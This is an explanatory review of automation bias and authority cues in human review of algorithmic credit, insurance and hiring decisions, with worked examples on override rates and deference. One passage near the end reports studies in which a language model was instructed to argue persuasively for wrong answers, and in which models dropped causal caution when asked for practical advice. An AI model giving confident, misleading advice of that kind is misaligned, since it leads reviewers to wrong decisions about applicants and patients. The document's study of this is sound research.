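# Authority cues and automation bias in human review of algorithmic lending, insurance and hiring decisions

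## What a human reviewer does, and how to tell whether review works

Lenders, insurers and employers use algorithms to sort applications and claims. The algorithm, which may be a machine-learning model or a list of if-then rules, takes in data about a case and produces a score or a recommendation. In many organisations, a person called the reviewer then looks at the recommendation before it takes effect and can approve or change it. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override.

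Human reviewers are used because algorithms make mistakes that someone who reads the file may notice. European data protection authorities doubt that this happens reliably. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, calls it misleading to assume that combining human judgement with machine output is inherently superior. CNIL (2024), the French authority, says human intervention can make results worse, because some reviewers accept a system's suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

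### Three settings

In lending, the reviewer is a loan officer or an underwriter (the employee who decides whether the lender should take on a risk), and the algorithm supplies a risk score. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), draws on interviews with people who work with such scores and describes a traffic-light system. Credit bureaus supply scores, which the bank's own model turns into a signal. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority over green and red cases, so they are not reviewers, though a customer could easily think they are. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave whose situation the rules did not cover. He never expected the bank to offer them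 a mortgage until a caseworker told him to process the application by hand.

A recruiter or hiring manager usually works from a ranked list or a "fit" score that a tool computes from written applications and skills tests. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers how employers use these scores. The ICO published the report in March 2026 after engaging with over 30 employers, according to the law firm summary *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Employers generally told the ICO that managers review the scores on a dashboard and pick candidates by hand.

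In health insurance, the reviewer may face a proposed denial. American insurers often demand prior authorization, which means they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, describes how insurers use automation to process millions of claims, and how AI can predict coverage decisions from past ones. The US government is trying something similar in Medicare through a model called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. Contractors use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians to check requests for selected services. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to conduct a medical review before a contractor tells a provider that a service does not meet the coverage criteria.

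These arrangements differ in which cases a person sees, and therefore in which mistakes the person can catch. A reviewer who must approve every case can in principle catch both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Under WISeR, a clinician checks proposed rejections, but the guide doesn't require this for approvals, so a wrong approval may go through without a clinician seeing it. The bank's risk analyst sees only the yellow cases, and so misses any case wrongly marked green or red. A reviewer who hears appeals sees only the decisions that someone contests, usually with an earlier decision on file. Under WISeR, a provider can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to speak with a specialist. It can also perform the service anyway, have the claim denied and then appeal.

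What reviewers do can also differ from the prescribed procedure. In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager is trained to review every candidate but in practice reads the "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones, and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The manager nominally approves every decision, but in effect chooses only among the candidates the tool rated highly, while the tool's ratings determine who is rejected without a real review.

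### Ways to rely on an algorithm, good and bad

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. The manager who rejects the red candidates at a glance is a fair example. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows advice that is wrong, as when a clinician confirms a proposed denial although the patient's records meet the coverage criteria. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an underwriter sees no warning on a loan application and fails to notice that the payslip and the form name different employers. A related term, complacency, means monitoring too little a system that is usually right. Human factors researchers have studied it mainly in people who supervise machines.

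Accepting a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove automation bias. The clinician may have read the records carefully and made a mistake they would also have made without the algorithm. To attribute the error to the advice, one has to know what the same reviewer, or a comparable one, would have decided without it. Very few workplaces are set up to find that out, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

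The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a loan officer might see one borrower with a good score default, and afterwards trust her impressions from interviews over the score. This is algorithm aversion if her impressions predict repayment less well than the score does, but she is right to ignore the score if they predict it better.

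Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A recruiter relies appropriately when he advances the top-ranked candidates because their work samples support the ranking, and also advances one whom the tool marked down for a career break irrelevant to the job. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that this requires an ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who always follows an accurate system will score well but, on their account, is merely complying.

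That definition is demanding. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 and the reviewer cannot tell which case it gets wrong. The reviewer's best policy is to accept every output, yet under the definition this is not appropriate reliance. It seems better to say that the reviewer is acting sensibly but the review adds nothing.

### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

The rate at which reviewers agree with the algorithm is the easiest thing to measure, but a high rate is not evidence that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions or that the system works well.

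For example, two reviewers might each check the same 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts 97% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, while Reviewer B accepts 99% and 60%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 900) | 873 | 891 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 100) | 80 | 60 |
| Agreement with the algorithm | 95.3% | 95.1% |
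| Overrides | 47 | 49 |
| Overrides that were correct | 20 | 40 |
| Correct final decisions | 893 | 931 |

Reviewers A and B agree with the algorithm at almost the same rate, but A makes 893 correct decisions and B makes 931. The algorithm alone would have made 900. A lender that ranked its staff by agreement would put A first. If it then pressed both reviewers to agree every time, it would gain seven correct decisions on A's cases and lose 31 on B's.

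In general, let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer accepts. Then

$$\text{agreement} = pa + (1-p)w, \qquad \text{correct} = pa + (1-p)(1-w).$$

The algorithm alone gets $p$ correct, so review helps only if $(1-p)(1-w) > p(1-a)$: the reviewer must repair more wrong recommendations than she spoils right ones. With a good algorithm this is harder than it sounds, since there are so many more right recommendations to spoil. At 90% accuracy, a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors has to override fewer than about 2.2% of the right recommendations to come out ahead. A overrides 3%. (All this treats every mistake as equally costly. A lender may well lose more on a default than on a good borrower it turned away, and the sum then needs weights.)

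An agreement rate of 95.1% across 1,000 decisions means that reviewers overrode the algorithm 49 times, but it doesn't show whether those overrides were right. If the algorithm alone was correct in 900 cases, the number of correct final decisions could range from 851, if every override was mistaken, to 949, if every override was correct.

An override rate does not show how many of the overrides were correct, so *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, pairs it with override accuracy. The same paper shows that override rates are hard to compare across settings. They average near 90% in clinical decision support, but there an "override" means that a doctor dismissed a pop-up alert, which is very different from reversing a loan decision. To measure accuracy, organisations need a record of overrides, and the ICO's *Human review*, an audit toolkit, tells them to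 log each one with the reviewer's reasons. The log will not capture errors of commission, however, because a reviewer who makes one accepts a wrong recommendation instead of overriding it.

Experimenters have had the same problem. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people's decisions agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to measure reliance on good advice and bad advice separately. For numerical advice, such as a credit limit, another measure is the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own first figure toward the algorithm's, as a share of the distance between the two. An underwriter who starts at $12,000,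 sees a recommendation of $20,000 and settles on $18,000 has given it a weight of 0.75, but that figure doesn't show whether she should have moved at all.

Two finer measures leave out the cases in which the reviewer and the algorithm agreed from the start, since that agreement may be coincidence. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switch to the algorithm's advice when they were first wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own judgement when they were first right and the advice was wrong. For example, an underwriter who judged 30 files correctly before seeing wrong advice on them, and kept her judgement on 12, has a relative self-reliance of 40%.

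These are probably the best measures available, but they require reviewers to record a judgement before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies collected one, but a manager who opens a dashboard that already shows the scores leaves no such record. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay people or crowd workers, so even well-measured results need some care when applied to underwriters.

### Why the right answer is hard to know

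The example of A and B assumed that someone knows which 100 recommendations were wrong. A researcher running an experiment does know, but often nobody at a bank does.

A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring and credit repayment among the fields where researchers have encountered it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender also can't observe repayment when an approved applicant declines the terms offered.

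Loan outcomes give a lopsided record of reviewers' errors. If a reviewer goes along with a wrong approval, the error may show up months later as a default, but a wrong rejection never shows up because no loan is made. Even a sound loan can carry a 5% risk of default, so outcomes show whether a reviewer's judgement was good only over many cases.

Restricting the analysis to approved applicants does not solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair the algorithms are for applicants as a whole. Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing rejected applicants' missing outcomes, for instance by extrapolating from approved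 applicants.

Extrapolation from recorded data assumes that a rejected applicant would have behaved like an approved one with the same record. But reviewers are there largely because they may see things the record lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the general point that algorithmic and human decisions are harder to compare when the human had information that the algorithm did not. Extrapolation is therefore least reliable in the cases where a good reviewer would be useful.

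Differences between reviewers can partly make up for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) observes that an applicant rejected by a strict loan officer might have got the loan from a lenient one. If files go to officers largely at random, the outcomes of the lenient officer's extra loans give some idea of how the strict officer's rejected applicants would have fared. This method doesn't work for applicants whom every officer rejects. An organisation can also test reviewers by mixing seeded cases, which are files with a known right answer, into their ordinary work.

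In health insurance, a patient or doctor can appeal a denial and have someone review it again, but the results of appeals give only a wide range for the share of denials that were wrong. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, published by KFF, reports that patients or providers appealed 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of Medicare, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all denials, fully or partly. If every uncontested denial was sound, at most 9% of denials were wrong. If the uncontested denials were as weak as the contested ones, about 81% were wrong. People presumably appeal more readily when they have a strong case, which would put the true share below 81%.

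A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF collected the largest insurers' 2025 figures for non-urgent requests. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. Some of those requests may simply have lacked a document at first. Procedure may also explain part of the gap between the markets. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look harder at the first appeal. The figures also cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm had proposed them.

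Because measurement is this difficult, three questions need separate answers. Does automation bias occur when people review decisions about loans, claims and job applicants? Do authority cues, such as an expert label on the advice or a manager's endorsement, make reviewers accept wrong recommendations they would otherwise have rejected? Which procedures help reviewers catch more errors without leading them to reject good advice?

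## Automation bias in human factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described the difficulty of checking an automated decision long before lenders had machine-learning models, mainly by looking at control rooms and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants whose designers automated the work because they thought operators unreliable, then left the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed to evidence that even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also noticed a problem that a loan officer would recognise. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and uses more information to make them, the operator can't check a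 decision by working it out again and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse means relying on it too much, which includes automation bias. Disuse means neglecting it when it would help, for example by ignoring an alarm after too many false ones. Abuse means automating a task without considering the effect on the people who remain, and it is committed by designers and managers. A recruiter who accepts a tool's rejections without checking them because she has one afternoon to review 400 applications is misusing the tool, but under this scheme part of the fault lies with whoever set up the job.

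### The simulated-flight experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Both that report and *Safety in Avionics* (2000), an Aviation Today trade article about the 1999 paper, describe 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid.

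Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, and at the same time had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. The eight trials lasted a little over eight minutes each and contained 100 events in all. For half the students, an on-screen panel showed when an event occurred and how to respond. It missed six events that needed a response and showed a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenter had warned these students that the aid could fail either way, and that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who kept checking the gauges and the map could therefore have avoided every error.

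| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to ordinary events (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events that the aid did not announce (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but the reported average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%.) Errors of commission, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions, were even more common. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

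In the 1999 paper, students with the automated aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, because they handled more of the ordinary events correctly. Students without the aid did better on the events where it failed, a disparity that Aviation Today wrote "should set off alarm bells". Those events are the basis for the abstract's statement that participants without automation outperformed those who had it.

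A rough calculation shows how reliable the aid had to be. It gained the students 11.18 correct responses over 88 ordinary events, or 0.127 per event, and cost them 6.19 over the 12 events on which it failed, or 0.516 per event. If $f$ is the share of events on which the aid fails, having it is better than not having it when

$$0.127\,(1-f) > 0.516\,f,$$

which holds as long as $f$ is below about 20%. The real figure was 12%. This is only an illustration, since students would probably have watched a worse aid more closely. It also counts every event equally, and in a real aircraft the one missed gauge may be the one that matters.

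The students relied on the aid enough to make these errors, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for errors of commission. However, they answered the questionnaire about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

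Skitka then ran a similar experiment with 144 other students, who on average followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Pairs did no better than people working alone. She notes that a companion study also found the problem among pilots in two-person crews, which is evidence that it isn't limited to undergraduates earning course credit.

### Where the attention goes

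The most influential explanation comes from Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They start from the fact that people can attend to only so much at once. An underwriter with forty files, a phone and an inbox has to keep choosing where to look, mostly without thinking about it. Suppose she spends hours in her first month checking the income figures behind every risk score, and the score fits the figures each time. Because the checks changed nothing, she gradually checks less and spends the time on work that clearly needs her attention.

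When the model eventually misreads an income, she isn't looking at the payslip. She doesn't find out that she missed an error, so her habit of not checking gets stronger. If she catches an error, she starts checking the payslips again, at least for a while.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, though researchers had mostly treated them as separate problems. In their account, both arise when a reliable system draws attention away from the raw evidence, and this inattention can lead to errors of omission and commission.

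Paying less attention to a reliable system isn't foolish in itself. Let $e$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal this, $L$ the loss from an uncaught error and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

$$e\,d\,L > c.$$

If the error rate is 1%, a check reveals half the errors, and each error loses $2,000, checking one file saves $10 on average. If the check takes 20 minutes of an underwriter's time at $40 an hour, it costs about $13, and she is right to skip it. At a 2% error rate, she would be wrong to skip it, because the check would save $20. But she can only estimate the error rate $e$ from the errors she has noticed, and the less she checks, the fewer she notices. So she may go on skipping checks well after they have become worthwhile.

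One of Skitka's results fits the attention account poorly. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other work, they should have steered better with it, but she found no significant difference in their steering. They also didn't report that the task was easier. Perhaps the attention they saved was too little to show up in the steering scores, or perhaps they watched less, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

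### Three routes to the same error

An underwriter might approve a loan because the applicant has a good score, even though the payslip and the application form name different employers. She may never have opened the payslip, may have looked at it without taking in the employer's name, or may have noticed the mismatch and assumed that the model had allowed for it. The wrong approval looks the same in the bank's records in each case.

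Only an underwriter who sees that the payslip contradicts the model, and discounts it, has to believe that the model is more reliable than the payslip. One who doesn't open the payslip may have no opinion about this, or may even think, as Skitka's students did, that the aid makes quite a lot of mistakes. Trust can still contribute to not looking, since people have less reason to check a source they trust. But deciding that a check isn't worth the time takes much less trust than believing the model despite contrary evidence.

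The hardest of these failures to detect is looking at information without processing it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which participants called up the readings they needed to see that an automated diagnosis was wrong, but accepted it anyway. They suggest that the participants looked at the readings but paid too little attention to notice the conflict. A bank that logs which documents its underwriters open would record the same behavior as a proper check.

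To find out whether her students had failed to look or had looked and discounted what they saw, Skitka wrote scenarios in which everyone saw both sources. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, at three levels each, and the distance to the nearest airport. A choice that followed the computer scored +1, and one that followed the gauges scored −1.

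The students' average score was close to zero (0.01). A higher score would have indicated that they discounted the gauges because a computer contradicted them. In a similar study, 69 students imagined a car whose onboard computer and gauges disagreed about the engine, and the average was −0.01. In the plane scenario, students mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, whether the airport was near or far. Skitka concluded that the errors of commission in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges and the map.

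The plane scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, which she took as a sign that some students favoured the computer and others the gauges. But in six of the 18 versions, the two sources were equally reliable. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and sided with the computer when they were equal, would score 6/18, or 0.33. So the students in these two clusters may have differed only in how they broke ties.

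This is decent evidence that people don't automatically rank a computer above other sources, but it is weaker evidence about how they review case files. The students could read the reliability of each source as a percentage. Nobody tells a claims reviewer that the model is right 80% of the time and the treating doctor's letter 90% of the time, so she has to judge for herself which to believe, and she may choose the more impressive source. An authority cue seems most likely to matter here, because a label such as "expert-validated" gives her a reason to believe the model over the letter, and could also lead her to think she needn't read the letter at all.

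### What makes these errors more or less likely

A more reliable system gives wrong advice less often, but people tend to catch a smaller share of the errors it does make. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which people missed far more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, presumably because varying reliability gave them a reason to keep watching.

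Rare errors are harder to catch for a related reason. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 20 files a day sees about one wrong recommendation in a working week, among 99 good ones. Experiments are too short to study errors that rare, so they use higher error rates. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, and studies of medical advice have used even higher rates. These experiments may therefore understate the share of errors that reviewers would miss at work, although reviewers would also see fewer errors there.

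The evidence on workload seems to fit the attention account only partly. A heavy workload may well make automation bias worse, but apparently people also follow wrong advice without one. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly when people had several tasks to do at once. When watching the automation was their only job, they noticed its failures much more often. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. Pooling four of the studies, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of an error of commission by 26% compared with having no decision support. Three of those four studies gave people a single task.

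The 26% is a relative increase. If clinicians without advice would get 20 out of 100 difficult cases wrong, those who received wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. The increase leaves out the errors that people would have made anyway, which may make it look modest. The estimate rests on only four studies, all from before 2012 and so about much simpler software than today's.

Goddard and colleagues also list time pressure and task complexity among the factors that may affect automation bias. In the sum above, a deadline raises $c$, because spending twenty minutes on one payslip leaves less time for the next file. A complicated file also raises $c$ and probably lowers $d$, since a reviewer can read all of it and still miss what is wrong.

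Experience helps in one way and may hurt in another. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

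| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The fall in accuracy is large, but it isn't comparable with Goddard's 26% because it is the difference between results with right advice and results with wrong advice, so part of it comes from the help that the right advice gave. But the radiologists were professionals doing a task from their own job, unlike the participants in most studies in this field.

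PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a healthcare trade publication, calls the evidence on how experience affects reliance conflicting. Clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with a system can also dull their attention and lead them to doubt their instincts. An underwriter with twenty years in lending and five years with the same scoring model has experience both in the job and with the tool, and the research does not make clear which would have the stronger effect.

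### From the cockpit to the case file

Some of these findings apply to lending, insurance and hiring better than others. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that had entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student could miss it by looking elsewhere, whereas a loan application stays on the screen until the underwriter decides. Bainbridge's point about half an hour of watching also has little bearing on the underwriter's work, since she isn't waiting for something to happen. Errors of commission are much closer to her situation, because she can approve a recommendation without first opening the payslip.

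The evidence in a file is also less trustworthy than the gauges were. The students knew that the gauges were always right, so following an instruction that contradicted them was a mistake. But an applicant can forge a payslip, and an interviewer's impression may predict job performance poorly. A recruiter who trusts a test score over her own conflicting impression may be right to do so. Checking the aid in the simulator meant reading a gauge, whereas checking a recommendation against a case file often means making a second judgement, which takes longer and is itself uncertain.

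Clinicians reading test results do work closer to file review, because they judge separate cases and can look at the raw evidence for as long as they like. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth the patient received unnecessary drugs. The software was much simpler than current AI systems, but confirming or rejecting its readings was much like an underwriter's task.

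For a long time, there was no direct evidence that findings on automation bias from aviation applied to hiring. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of personnel selection, reported no known earlier studies of automation bias in AI-based preselection of applicants, and noted that tests of ways to avoid the bias came mostly from aviation and medicine.

Feedback is probably the most important difference. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out very soon, while an underwriter may not learn of a bad approval for months and may never learn of a wrong rejection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.5. The researchers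 had the model argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student's group, and against the student's own answer in the fifth.

These students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right accepted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked a question on which each student felt unsure. Students with the always-wrong assistant rated it as frequently incorrect, so many of them followed advice from a source they knew was poor, much as the students in the flight simulator had.

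The same researchers then repeated the experiment without feedback, and the assistant's record no longer made a difference. Jones and colleagues report that, across the four experiments, participants who got feedback followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Reviewers who never learn how their cases turned out are in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

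These percentages may not apply directly to underwriters. In the first experiment, the students got 49% of the original questions right, which is no better than guessing between two options. They had little knowledge to help them resist a confident argument, and an experienced underwriter has more. The model was also instructed to be as persuasive as possible. But underwriters, too, seem unlikely to work out how reliable an adviser is from its advice alone, even over several conversations, so someone would have to tell them when it was wrong.

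Most of the older experiments concern systems that displayed an alert, a reading or a rating, whereas a language model also produces explanations. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that these models use the same voice in every field, including those where the user cannot check them. This plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

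*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when its advice was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists automation bias as one way AI may affect people's ability to make their own decisions.

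Okumura's own experiment examined the advice models give, not how people respond to it. He gave four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, descriptions of correlations that did not justify a causal conclusion. When he asked for an academic assessment, the models avoided making a causal claim in at least 91.7% of responses. When he asked for practical advice, they did so in at most 18.3%. If the same happens when an underwriter asks an assistant whether to approve a loan, she will seldom see the expression of doubt that might have prompted her to recheck the file.

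A risk score comes without arguments, which may make it easier to resist. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an assistant were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. If a lender replaces its traffic-light signal with an assistant that can discuss each case, its underwriters may therefore accept more wrong recommendations, even if the underlying model is the same.

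## Expert labels and status: when deference is justified and when it is an error

A lender can make its underwriters take a risk score more seriously without changing the model behind it. It can rename the score "Expert Credit Assessment", display a certificate beside it, or add a recommendation from the head of risk. Each is an authority cue, meaning a sign of status, expertise or official backing attached to advice.

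Following a cue isn't always a mistake, because a cue is evidence of accuracy if advice that carries it is right more often than advice that doesn't. Few patients have seen figures on their doctor's accuracy, for example, but they are usually right to take the doctor's advice, since medical schools and licensing boards turn away many people who would give worse advice.

An underwriter who sees a credit model labelled "expert" can't tell how much to trust the label without knowing how the model got it. Suppose one model in five is right on 90% of files and the others are right on 70%, so a model picked at random is right 74% of the time. If every vendor prints "expert" on its product, an underwriter who sees the word should still expect 74%. But suppose an outside tester awards the label, and 90% of the good models and 10% of the poor ones pass the test. Out of every 100 models, 18 good ones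 and 8 poor ones then carry the label, so a labelled model is right about 84% of the time.

A cue can also change what a reviewer does without changing what she believes. People follow a source under informational influence because they think it is more likely to be right, and under normative influence because they expect disagreement to bring disapproval, blame or a penalty. Suppose an insurer's medical director has endorsed a model that proposes denials. A claims reviewer might approve a wrong denial because she assumes the director tested the model, which is informational influence. Under normative influence, she might approve a denial she thinks is wrong because her manager brings up overrides at her appraisal.

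The insurer's records look the same either way, but the remedies differ. Telling the reviewer the model's true error rate may help if she overrates the model, but not if she already thinks the advice is wrong and is afraid to say so. Most experiments on expert labels concern informational influence, since the participants have no manager to please and lose nothing by disagreeing with the adviser.

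### When a disagreement is a reason to yield

Suppose an underwriter must decide whether an applicant will repay, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely before she opens the file. On her own she is right 75% of the time. An adviser, which could be a model or a colleague, also gives an answer, and the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If $r$ is her accuracy and $q$ is the adviser's, then

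$$P(\text{adviser right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + r(1-q)}.$$

A reviewer who is right 75% of the time disagrees with her adviser on a yes-or-no decision, and their errors are independent. If she estimates that the adviser is right 70% of the time, the probability that the adviser is right in this case is 43.75% (0.175/0.400), and she should keep her own answer. If an "expert" label raises that estimate to 90%, the probability is 75% (0.225/0.300), and she should accept the adviser's answer.

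She is reasoning correctly in both cases, so if the label has no basis, the fault lies with whoever attached it. If the adviser's true accuracy is then still 70%, the adviser is right in only 43.75% of their disagreements. They disagree on 400 of 1,000 files. By yielding every time, she corrects 175 of her own mistakes but gives up 225 correct answers, so she ends with 700 correct decisions instead of 750.

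The formula gives more than one half whenever $q$ is greater than $r$, so she should yield to an adviser that is more accurate than she is. A false label therefore does harm only on files where her accuracy lies between the adviser's real accuracy and the accuracy she credits it with. Suppose she sees equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants, and knows that she is right on 95% of the salaried ones and 55% of the self-employed ones, an average of 75%. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, she should yield to it on the self-employed applicants and overrule it on the salaried ones, which gives her 825 correct decisions in 1,000. If the label convinces her that the adviser is right 90% of the time, she will still yield and overrule on the same applicants.

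The user's ability to tell good advice from bad is central to *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989), an early paper on computer advice. In its example, a user is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the aid's advice but can't tell which half is good. Considering and rejecting advice takes time, so the user's accuracy on the remaining problems falls to 40%. Together they are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the user instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the figure rises to about 66%. That is still below the aid's 70%, so even a moderately discerning user would do better to accept everything.

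The assumption of independent errors is often false. An underwriter and a model that both rely on the same forged payslip will make the same mistake. If $b$ is the share of files that both get right, the adviser is right in

$$\frac{q-b}{(q-b)+(r-b)}$$

of the disagreements. This is still more than half only if $q$ is greater than $r$, so shared errors don't change whom she should follow. They do make the answer more lopsided. With a 70% adviser, independent errors give $b = 0.525$. If $b$ is 0.65 instead, the adviser is right in only a third of the disagreements, and yielding to it is a worse policy in each of them, though there are fewer.

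### Measuring authority-cued error

An authority-cued error is the acceptance of wrong advice that the reviewer would have rejected had the same advice come without the cue. Nobody can observe one person's decision on one file both with and without a label, so researchers have to compare rates. If $w$ is again the share of wrong recommendations accepted, then

$$\text{authority-cued error rate} = w_{\text{cue}} - w_{\text{no cue}},$$

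with the same cases and the same accuracy of advice on both sides. If a vendor releases a better model and calls it "expert" on the same day, a comparison of the months before and after will mix the effect of the label with the effect of the improvement.

This rate alone doesn't show whether a cue is harmful overall. In the table below, the underwriter from the example keeps her own answer when there is no label and always defers to the adviser when there is one. The adviser's true accuracy is 70% in one case and 90% in the other.

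| Per 1,000 files | 70% adviser, no label | 70% adviser, "expert" label | 90% adviser, no label | 90% adviser, "expert" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 525 of 700 | 700 of 700 | 675 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 75 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 25 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 750 | 700 | 750 | 900 |

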